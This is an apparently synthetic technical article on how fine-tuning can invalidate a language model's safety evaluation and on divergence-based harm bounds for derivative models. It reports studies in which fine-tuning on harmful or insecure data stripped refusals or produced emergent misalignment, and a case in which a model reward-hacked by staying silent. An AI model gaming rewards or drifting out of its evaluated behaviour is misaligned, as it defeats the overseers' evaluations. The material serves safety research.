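# Constraining fine-tuning so that a model's safety evaluation stays valid

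## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety evaluation

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Companies use it to adapt a general language model to one job, such as answering medical questions or sorting customer complaints. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to every prompt, so it can also change behaviour unrelated to the job. This is a problem for safety evaluation, in which a developer measures how often a model gives harmful responses, because the result describes only the weights that were tested and may not hold after fine-tuning.

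Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the example of a chatbot for high-school students. Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it refuses nearly every harmful request. A customer then fine-tunes it on harmless lesson material and relies on the original test instead of running a new one. Nobody knows whether the chatbot still refuses as reliably, because nobody has tested the fine-tuned model. Repeating the evaluation would answer the question for this chatbot, but popular models have a great many derivatives. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face, a public repository. It would help if developers could limit fine-tuning so that the original result remained informative about the new model.

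The reference model is the model that the developer evaluated and that fine-tuning starts from. A derivative model is any model produced by fine-tuning the reference model. The harm rate is the share of a model's responses to a stated set of prompts that a stated judge marks as harmful. A harm bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, held with a stated confidence, such as "below 1% on these prompts, with 95% confidence".

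### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Most fine-tuning is supervised: the dataset pairs each prompt with the response that the model should give. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, example $i$ consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message $u_i$ and a target response $a_i$. Starting from weights $\theta$, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

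$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Fine-tuning makes the $m$ target responses as probable as it can. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to shift each weight to make the targets more probable, shifts the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

The sum includes only the customer's examples, none of which is a request for help with a poisoning. If a change to the weights makes the lesson answers slightly better and the refusals much weaker, the sum reflects only the improvement.

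In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts instead of being given target responses. A scoring rule or a second model gives each response a reward, and the update makes responses with high rewards more probable. This suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Like the supervised formula, the reward doesn't measure how the model responds to unrelated prompts. Reinforcement learning also risks reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Most of the measurements below come from supervised fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

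### How an automatic judge scores responses

A safety evaluation can involve thousands of responses for each version of a model, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5, using the policy, the instruction and a rating rubric. Their harm rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

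*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models more cheaply, using the 440 unsafe instructions of SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with 44 risk categories. The judge was a small Mistral model that the benchmark's makers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled responses to decide whether a response fulfils the request. Its agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance. That is good, but the judge can still err, and its error rate may differ between the reference model and its derivatives.

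### Harmless data can raise the harm rate

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune over the internet. In a deliberate attack that cost less than $0.20, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of questions and answers that many developers use to teach models to follow instructions, also weakened both models' safety, though less severely. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness.

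Fraser and colleagues later tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the same two collections that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times. All four combinations became substantially more harmful, by amounts that varied with the random seed. As a control, they had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and trained it on its own answers. Its harm rate ended far lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the harm comes from the new content or format rather than from the fine-tuning process itself. Training on data close to what the model would have written anyway seems to reduce safety only a little, which is some reason to hope that limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model could work.

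The best source of more recent figures across several models is *SafeGene*, by Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), although its main purpose is to present a repair method. They fine-tuned five open models on four tasks unrelated to safety: sorting news articles (AG News), classifying the sentiment of a sentence (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). Each run used 9,000 training examples. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 3,013 harmful instructions from three benchmarks and had Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model, judge the responses. The attack success rate, which is the harm rate on such instructions, rose from 32.21% to 39.91% on average across all models, tasks and benchmarks.

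| Model | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.69% | 42.86% | +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.96% | 50.99% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.55% | 41.87% | +13.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.12% | 23.66% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.71% | 40.19% | +3.5 |
| Average | 32.21% | 39.91% | +7.7 |

Three of the five models account for almost all of the average increase, and all three are Qwen models, although Wang and colleagues count the five as separate families. Fine-tuning on news classification did the most damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising its harm rate on the BeaverTails benchmark from 45.82% to 68.49%. The same data made GLM-4-9B slightly safer.

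The starting rates are also high, in large part because of the judge. To check the Qwen2.5-7B results, Wang and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, grade a sample of 2,400 responses. It counted 56 successful attacks before fine-tuning and 80 after, which puts both rates between 2% and 4%, whereas Beaver-dam-7B had found 32% and 43%. The rate rose by roughly the same proportion under both judges, but its level differed more than tenfold, so a harm bound means little unless it names the judge.

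Published fine-tuned models show the same unevenness. Han and Takahashi scored public derivatives of two small models by majority vote among three judges. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B were on average 4.9 points less safe than the official chat version, though their makers had deliberately made some of them unsafe. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were 0.7 points safer on average. That average includes a coding model that lost 13.5 points of safety and a function-calling model (one trained to operate other software) that gained 18.5. However, the function-calling model's score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30 points.

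Knowing the field a model is fine-tuned for is also not enough to predict whether it will become safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the models they were derived from and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

### Emergent misalignment

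In the cases so far, fine-tuning mostly made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. It can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. This is called emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how the model behaves on unrelated prompts.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is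 the fairer estimate. Training on secure code had no such effect, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same insecure code had little effect when the data presented it as teaching material. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about their writer's intentions, as well as on the flaws in the code.

Replications have had mixed results. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a test of nine open models in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, against 0.07% without it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained twelve open models on insecure code and, as a control, trained the same models separately on secure code. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse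 than their controls in each of two training runs.

Their most practical finding is that the models had usually learned the task before they became misaligned. They saved copies of each model during training, and stopping at the last copy without statistically significant misalignment kept 93% of the task learning on average, although one run kept only 75%. The lack of a significant difference doesn't guarantee that a copy is safe, but the result suggests that some of the changes to the weights add little performance and a lot of risk.

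The latest follow-up is also the most careful about measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, using a single run for each pair. They tested the models with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out any item from the same subject area as the training data. Two judges scored each response from 0 to 100, and a coherent response below 30 counted as misaligned. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, their measure is

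$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a $\Delta$ of 0.5.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the bad answers in the training data were responsible. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, so the training method may have had less effect on it.

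Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The results can be reconciled because the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion parameters, while the consistent cases in the older one all had more than 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can also produce the effect. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that traced it to reward hacking.

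An old evaluation can miss changes in behavior that it doesn't cover. When Domingues and colleagues put the eight original questions to their models trained on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 0.00. Their larger benchmark found that the same models had shifted towards discrimination, with an average $\Delta$ of 0.18. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a related case, in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look fine in chat evaluations, though it stayed misaligned on agentic tasks.

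In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This helps evaluators predict which prompts will get malicious answers first, but a bound must also cover the exceptions to this tendency.

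### The behavioural envelope, and who does the fine-tuning

An old evaluation can stay valid only if small changes to the model are tolerable, and there is some direct evidence that they are. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights drifted in a "danger direction", the way training on harmful data moves them. The weights drifted fast early on, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed and the score dropped below 1. In that run at least, the model tolerated a fair amount of drift before its safety deteriorated quickly.

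The behavioural envelope is the set of models close enough to the reference model for its harm bound, suitably loosened, to cover them. How to measure "close enough", and how much to loosen the bound, are mathematical questions. There are three broad ways to keep a derivative inside:

- Limit the outputs. Training carries a penalty for moving the model's responses away from those of the reference model. The usual measure of the distance is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses.
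- Limit the weights. Training may change only some of them, or only in certain directions. LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, already does this to a degree.
- Harden the model first. Before release, the developer trains the reference model so that later fine-tuning does less damage to its safeguards.

Who does the fine-tuning determines which of these three options are available. A developer that adapts its own model controls the data, the training program and the evaluation, so it can use all three, or just test the model again.

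A customer who fine-tunes on the developer's servers uploads a dataset and gets access to the resulting model but not its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could control only one training setting, the number of epochs. The developer runs the training and can build a limit into it, but the customer picks the data. Stanford HAI (2024) warned in a policy brief that this kind of access brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one.

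Anyone who holds the weights can write their own training program and leave out the penalties or restrictions the developer wanted. If a user is unwilling to apply them, the developer's only remaining option is to harden the model before release. A willing user can still apply them, but must also check the result. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that the derivative loses safety, not the released original, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the loss. That person may be out of reach by the time the model is in use. Han and Takahashi describe organisations that download a stranger's derivative and must decide whether to deploy it, though they have neither the training recipe nor the budget to redo the safety training.

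## Working out how much change a harm bound can survive

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random and samples one response to each from the reference model, and the judge marks none of the responses as harmful. The true harm rate may still be above zero. A model that gives a harmful response to one prompt in 5,000 would pass this test more than half the time.

To turn the clean result into a harm bound, the developer asks how high the harm rate could be before such a result became implausible. If the rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of no harmful response in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

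$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on the harm rate, $p_0$, is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one harmful response in more than 95% of such tests, so the developer can claim a harm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The claim depends on how the developer gathered the prompts. Three hundred requests, each reworded ten times, provide less information than 3,000 unrelated ones, and in the worst case they support a bound no tighter than 1%. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample and the settings the developer used to generate the responses.

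Fine-tuning then produces a derivative model with an unknown harm rate $p$. How high could $p$ be, given what the developer knows about how much the derivative differs from the original model?

### Reweighting the old responses

One possible approach is to reuse the 3,000 logged responses. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name "off-policy evaluation". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do, because trying out a bad policy on patients or customers can harm them.

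The standard tool is importance weighting, which multiplies each logged outcome by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used it to put confidence limits on a policy that nobody had yet run. For a language model, let $x_i$ be a prompt, $y_i$ the logged response, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $\pi$ the derivative. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimated harm rate of the derivative is

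$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

A logged response that the derivative would give twice as often as the reference model counts double. The developer only has to compute the derivative's probabilities for the logged responses, not generate new ones. The estimate is right on average as long as the reference model can produce every response that the derivative can.

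In a clean log, however, every $h_i$ is zero, so the estimate is zero for any derivative, including one trained to comply with every harmful request. The weighted outcomes are all zero too, so a confidence interval based on their spread has no width. A log with three harmful responses would be little better, because the estimate would measure how likely the derivative is to repeat those responses but would miss any new kind of harmful response.

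Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out how large this error can be in systems, such as recommenders, where the old policy never takes some of the available actions. The bias of importance weighting equals the expected reward on those actions, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on actions the old policy never takes, a learning program may choose it over the good one even with unlimited data.

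A language model gives every possible response some probability, but in a finite test a tiny probability is almost the same as zero. Suppose the derivative gives a harmful answer half the time on every prompt, and the reference model gives that answer once in a billion attempts. Almost any log of 3,000 responses from the reference model will contain only harmless answers, each half as likely under the derivative as under the reference model. The weights will then average 0.5, although in the long run they should average 1. The prompts and responses in the evaluation data, called the support, cover only half of what the derivative does.

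Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the expected average weight and the probability on missing actions add up to exactly 1, so the shortfall in the average weight measures how much probability has moved outside the support. A pessimistic developer can count all of that probability as harmful by scoring harmless responses as 1 and harmful ones as 0, then weighting the scores. Responses outside the support then add nothing to the total, just like harmful ones. In the example, the estimated harmless rate is 50%, so the harm rate is at most 50%, which is correct. Thomas and colleagues proved that a lower limit on the average score stays valid when support is missing, because no score is below zero.

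The choice of scoring also affects results in practice. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in an experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, ordinary importance weighting did much worse, because it gives unseen actions a reward of zero, which had become the best possible reward.

A pessimistic estimate is valid but can still be very imprecise. The weight of a long response is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so a few weights can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues measured this on a simplified 20-step control problem in which a simulated car must get out of a valley. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, though the largest in 100,000 runs was 316. The true average had to lie between 0 and 1, and the sample average was 0.191, but a standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower limit of −5,831,000. Their method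 gave a lower limit of 0.154. It caps every weighted score at a threshold, which can only lower the average, so the lower limit remains valid.

Even with this improvement, 3,000 responses give only a loose bound. If the derivative is identical to the reference model, every weight is 1, and the inequality of Thomas and colleagues gives a harm bound of 0.29%, almost three times the direct one. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 add about 2.5 percentage points to the bound. For responses of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), the weights vary that much when each token's probability typically changes by just 5%, if the changes are independent. In their test on simulated website visitors, Thomas and colleagues needed two million logged visits to guarantee that an advertising policy about 12% better than the old one was an improvement at all.

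*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. These approximations don't guarantee a bound. They may be reasonable for comparing the average performance of two policies, but they are a poor basis for a harm bound because they are least reliable when rare responses with huge weights determine the estimate.

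Sachdeva and colleagues instead recommended restricting the learner to policies that put no more than a chosen share of their probability on missing actions. This worked well on both of their datasets, one of images and one of credit-card transactions. Assuming the worst reward for missing actions usually gave poorer policies. The behavioural envelope applies the same idea of restricting the policy to fine-tuning, usually with a limit on KL divergence.

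### From KL divergence to a harm rate

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the derivative from the reference model is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To estimate the divergence, the developer samples responses from the derivative, takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the derivative than under the original model, and averages the results. This gives the divergence in nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero, and a divergence of 0.69 nats means that the derivative's responses are typically about twice as probable as they were under the original. If there are many prompts, the developer averages the divergence across them. The divergence also depends on the sampling settings. If a program always picks the most probable token, each model has one fixed response per prompt, and a single changed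 word makes the divergence infinite.

The judge labels each response harmful or harmless, and this grouping can't increase the divergence. Two models may differ in tone, length and vocabulary, but after their responses are labeled, only the share labeled harmful can still differ. The general rule is called the data processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) states it for any fixed function of the outcomes, and *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) derives the case of sorting outcomes into a finite number of groups.

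After the sorting, the derivative puts probability $p$ on the harmful pile and the reference model puts $p_0$ there. If $B$ is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence that fine-tuning may reach, then

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \;\le\; B.$$

The left side is zero when $p = p_0$ and grows as $p$ rises above it. The largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality is the harm bound for the derivative. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. Since $p_0$ is an upper limit on the reference model's harm rate, the true rate may be lower, but a lower starting rate would only lower the bound. The 95% confidence therefore carries over as long as the actual divergence is within the budget.

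This inequality is the tightest bound that the KL divergence alone can give. A fine-tuned model could raise the total probability of harmful responses from $p_0$ to $p$ while keeping the relative probabilities among harmful responses, and among harmless ones, unchanged. Its divergence would equal the left side exactly, so a model that reaches the bound is mathematically possible.

A looser version, Pinsker's inequality, is easier to use by hand:

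$$|p - p_0| \le \sqrt{B/2}.$$

The table applies both to the example, with $p_0 = 0.1\%$.

| Budget (nats per response) | Highest harm rate, exact inequality | Highest harm rate, Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1 | 22% | 71% |
| 2 | 39% | 100% |
| 6.9 | 100% | 100% |

Even a very small budget allows a large relative increase in the harm rate. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the rate could reach eight times the original bound. Keeping it from doubling requires a budget of about 0.0004 nats, or about 0.000002 nats if the budget is calculated with Pinsker's inequality. That inequality gives the same budget for a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% as for a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first takes a much bigger change in the model.

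At 6.9 nats, which is $\ln(1/p_0)$, the bound stops excluding anything. A general result in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a set of responses has total probability $\alpha$ under the reference model, a model that gives only responses from that set must have a divergence of at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from the reference. The paper applies this to responses that a safety filter accepts, but the algebra is the same for harmful ones. A derivative allowed 6.9 nats of divergence could therefore show a one-in-a-thousand behaviour in every response.

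The inequality also gives the smallest divergence that could produce a known increase in harm. The average rise of 7.7 points in *SafeGene* requires only 0.013 nats per response. The much larger jump in Qwen2.5-1.5B's harm rate after training on news classification requires about 0.10 nats. The real divergences were probably much larger, since fine-tuning changes many things besides harmfulness.

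Ten times as much testing of the original model reduces the final bound by less than half, because for any sizeable budget the bound depends on $p_0$ mainly through its logarithm. With no harmful response in 30,000 prompts, $p_0$ falls to 0.01%. A budget of 0.1 nats then allows a harm rate of 2.3% instead of 3.7%, and a budget of 1 nat allows 16% instead of 22%.

### Ordinary fine-tuning uses far more than these budgets

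Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 different ways and found that most settings gave a divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. The harm bound depends on the divergence of the whole response, which at these rates is roughly 2 to 30 nats over 100 tokens. At 2 nats, the bound allows a harm rate of up to 39%. Most of the range is above 6.9 nats, where the bound is useless. A response reaches 6.9 nats after about 345 tokens at 0.02 nats per token, and after about 23 tokens at 0.3.

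This conversion is only approximate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, note that the total divergence of a model that writes one token at a time exactly equals the expected sum of its per-token divergences. But multiplying an average by 100 assumes that responses are about 100 tokens long and that long and short responses diverge at the same rate per token. The divergence may instead be concentrated in the first few words, which often determine whether the model refuses or complies. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used their own prompts, and the divergence could be different on the developer's 3,000 prompts.

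No correction of this kind is likely to close the gap. Keeping the harm rate below 0.2% over 100 tokens would require an average of about 0.000004 nats per token, 1/5,000 of the low end of the measured range.

The 39% rate of harmful responses is a limit for the worst model within the budget, not an estimate for an ordinary fine-tuned model. A customer's lesson material has no particular tendency to produce the worst model, and a derivative can easily move by 2 nats just by adopting a new format, with no effect on its refusals. So the KL bound can't certify ordinary fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence that the fine-tuning did harm.

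Reinforcement learning deserves more caution, because reward hacking can use up the budget in ways the developer never considered. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training a copy of Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the teacher received more reward for more positive ones. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward.

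Cohen and colleagues trained teacher models with a hard limit on divergence from the original model built into the network, whereas most training programs only add a penalty. The teachers learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. With a limit of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the trained model settled into silence early, and staying silent then added little divergence. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the original model's teaching was rated better than the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version's in 89%.

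Spread over 256 tokens, these budgets are 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token, near the low end of the range for ordinary fine-tuning. But a total of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when the reference model shows it only once in 22,000 attempts, so the per-token averages make the limits look tighter than they are. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence, which is also the quantity needed for the harm bound.

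The experiment is limited as evidence about safety because silence does little harm and is a simple behaviour that the original model could easily produce. Detailed instructions for a crime would need many unlikely tokens in a row, which might take more nats. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because that model hadn't learned to earn much reward, so the remaining three show what successful optimisation does with the budget, but not how often optimisation succeeds.

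### Limits on the largest change

A KL budget is loose because it limits an average. A rare response can become hundreds of times more probable and add little to the total, provided that it remains fairly rare. A stricter rule would limit the change in every single response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\pi_0(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Adding up the harmful responses on both sides gives the harm bound immediately:

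$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0.$$

If no response may become more than twice as probable, the harm rate can at most double, from 0.1% to 0.2%. This limit corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.69$, which is much looser than 0.0004.

KL divergence and the ratio limit are two ends of one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* defines the divergence of order $\alpha$, which for a list of possible responses is

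$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln \sum_{y} \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the rule above. Higher orders give more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most. The grouping argument works for every order. For order 2 it gives

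$$p \le p_0 + \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\left(e^{D_2} - 1\right)}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.1\%$ again, the same numerical limit has a very different value depending on the quantity it applies to.

| Limit (nats per response) | Harm bound if it limits KL divergence | If it limits order-2 Rényi divergence | If it limits the largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
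| 1 | 22% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 39% | 8.1% | 0.74% |
| 6.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A derivative with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats may have an order-2 divergence of several nats and a largest ratio in the thousands, so a row of the table doesn't describe one model measured in three ways. Each column gives a better harm bound than the column to its left but rules out more fine-tuning.

The variance of the importance weights used in reweighting is exactly $e^{D_2} - 1$, where $D_2$ is the order-2 divergence, so the standard deviation of 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to a divergence of 0.22 nats. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses this relationship to build a confidence bound in which the order-2 divergence determines how much uncertainty the change of policy adds. A developer who limits this divergence therefore gets a direct harm bound and keeps the old log usable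 for reweighting.

The ratio limit gives the tightest harm bound, and the bound shrinks in proportion as the original test grows, provided the result is clean. With a clean result on 30,000 prompts, a limit of a factor of two gives a harm bound of 0.02%. But the limit is very hard to combine with useful fine-tuning. Ratios multiply from token to token, so a uniform limit that keeps a 100-token response from becoming more than twice as probable would let each token's probability rise by only 0.7%. A customer who wants answers in a new format needs some tokens to become many times more probable. The developer could apply the limit only to harmful requests, but would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

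Checking the limit is also difficult because a maximum, unlike an average, can't be estimated from a sample. All 3,000 sampled responses might have ratios below 2 while some response outside the sample has become 1,000 times more probable. The guarantee would have to come from the way the derivative generates its responses. For example, a program could run both models side by side and cap the probability of each token before choosing one. That roughly doubles the computation needed to run the model and is possible only where the developer controls the servers.

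### Which model comes first in the KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ averages over responses from the derivative, while $D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ averages over responses from the reference model. The second is more convenient because the developer can estimate it from the old log without generating new responses. Like reweighting, however, it is much worse at detecting new harms, because the responses in the log are harmless.

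In the example, a budget of 0.1 nats in this reversed direction allows a harm rate of 10%, compared with 3.7% in the right direction. A budget of 1 nat allows 64%, compared with 22%. The two directions differ most for a response that the reference model could never give. If the derivative gives it with any positive probability, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is infinite, so no finite budget permits it. But the reversed divergence can stay below 0.1 nats while the derivative gives that response 9.5% of the time.

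Cohen and colleagues defend the standard direction on these grounds. They also compare it with a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to any set of responses. A total variation limit of 1% would let the harm rate rise by one percentage point from any starting level, including zero. They prove that under such a limit, reinforcement learning raises the probability only of actions that earn the most reward. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions the developer wanted to prevent.

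It also matters that $\pi_0$ is the model the developer actually evaluated, because KL divergences don't add up the way ordinary distances do. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. But Cohen and colleagues prove that two models can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far apart.

This affects models that go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose each round has a budget of 0.01 nats, measured from the model it started with. The harm rate could reach 0.8% after the first round and 2.4% after the second. If the developer measured a divergence of 0.02 nats between the final model and the original reference model, the bound would be 1.2%. Someone who fine-tunes a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, as often happens on public repositories, can make that comparison only if the original is still available.

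### Which prompts the divergence covers

The inequality applies to a harm rate and a divergence measured on the same prompts. In the school chatbot example, a customer might report that the derivative hardly differs from the reference model on lesson questions. That small divergence doesn't limit how the derivative responds to a request for help with a poisoning. A derivative could have zero divergence from the reference model on every lesson question and still comply with every harmful request.

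Averaging divergence over both kinds of prompt can hide a large change on the harmful requests. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is a harmful request and the average divergence over all prompts is 0.01 nats. If all of that divergence fell on the harmful requests, they would average 1 nat each, and their harm rate could reach 22% instead of the 0.8% that 0.01 nats would allow. Sabbaghi and colleagues define their limit as an average over prompts so that fine-tuning can change a model a lot on the prompts that matter for its new task. That is sensible for the task, but a harm bound needs a separate measurement on prompts like those in the original test.

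The divergence budget applies only to harmful requests, not lesson questions, so the customer could in principle train the chatbot to teach in a completely new way and keep its harm bound. In practice, training on one kind of prompt often changes the responses to the other, as the experiments with harmless data showed. The harm bound also doesn't cover harmless questions, where emergent misalignment appears, unless the original test included them.

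To measure the divergence in the right direction, the developer must have the fine-tuned model respond to the safety prompts, the fixed set kept for checking its behaviour. The judge could then score those responses directly. The divergence is still useful during training, because the program can calculate it after every batch and correct the model before any harmful response appears.

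## Limiting how far the model's outputs move during training

Since a program can calculate the divergence after every batch, it can also include the divergence in what it minimises. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the reference model. The penalised loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)\big].$$

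The weight $\lambda$ sets an exchange rate. If it is 0.5, a change that adds one nat of divergence is worthwhile only when it lowers the task loss by more than 0.5. A developer can instead fix the divergence budget $B$ and let training do as well as it can within it:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)\big] \le B.$$

The constrained version sets a limit on divergence before training, and the developer can use that limit in the harm inequality. With a penalty, the developer has to measure the final divergence after training, because it depends on how far the task loss can fall.

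A fixed penalty weight is especially hard to choose in reinforcement learning, where the reward can jump. In their teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the model found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to stop that strategy kept the model from learning much. They switched to the hard limit and raised it gradually during training.

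### Choosing the weight, the direction and the text

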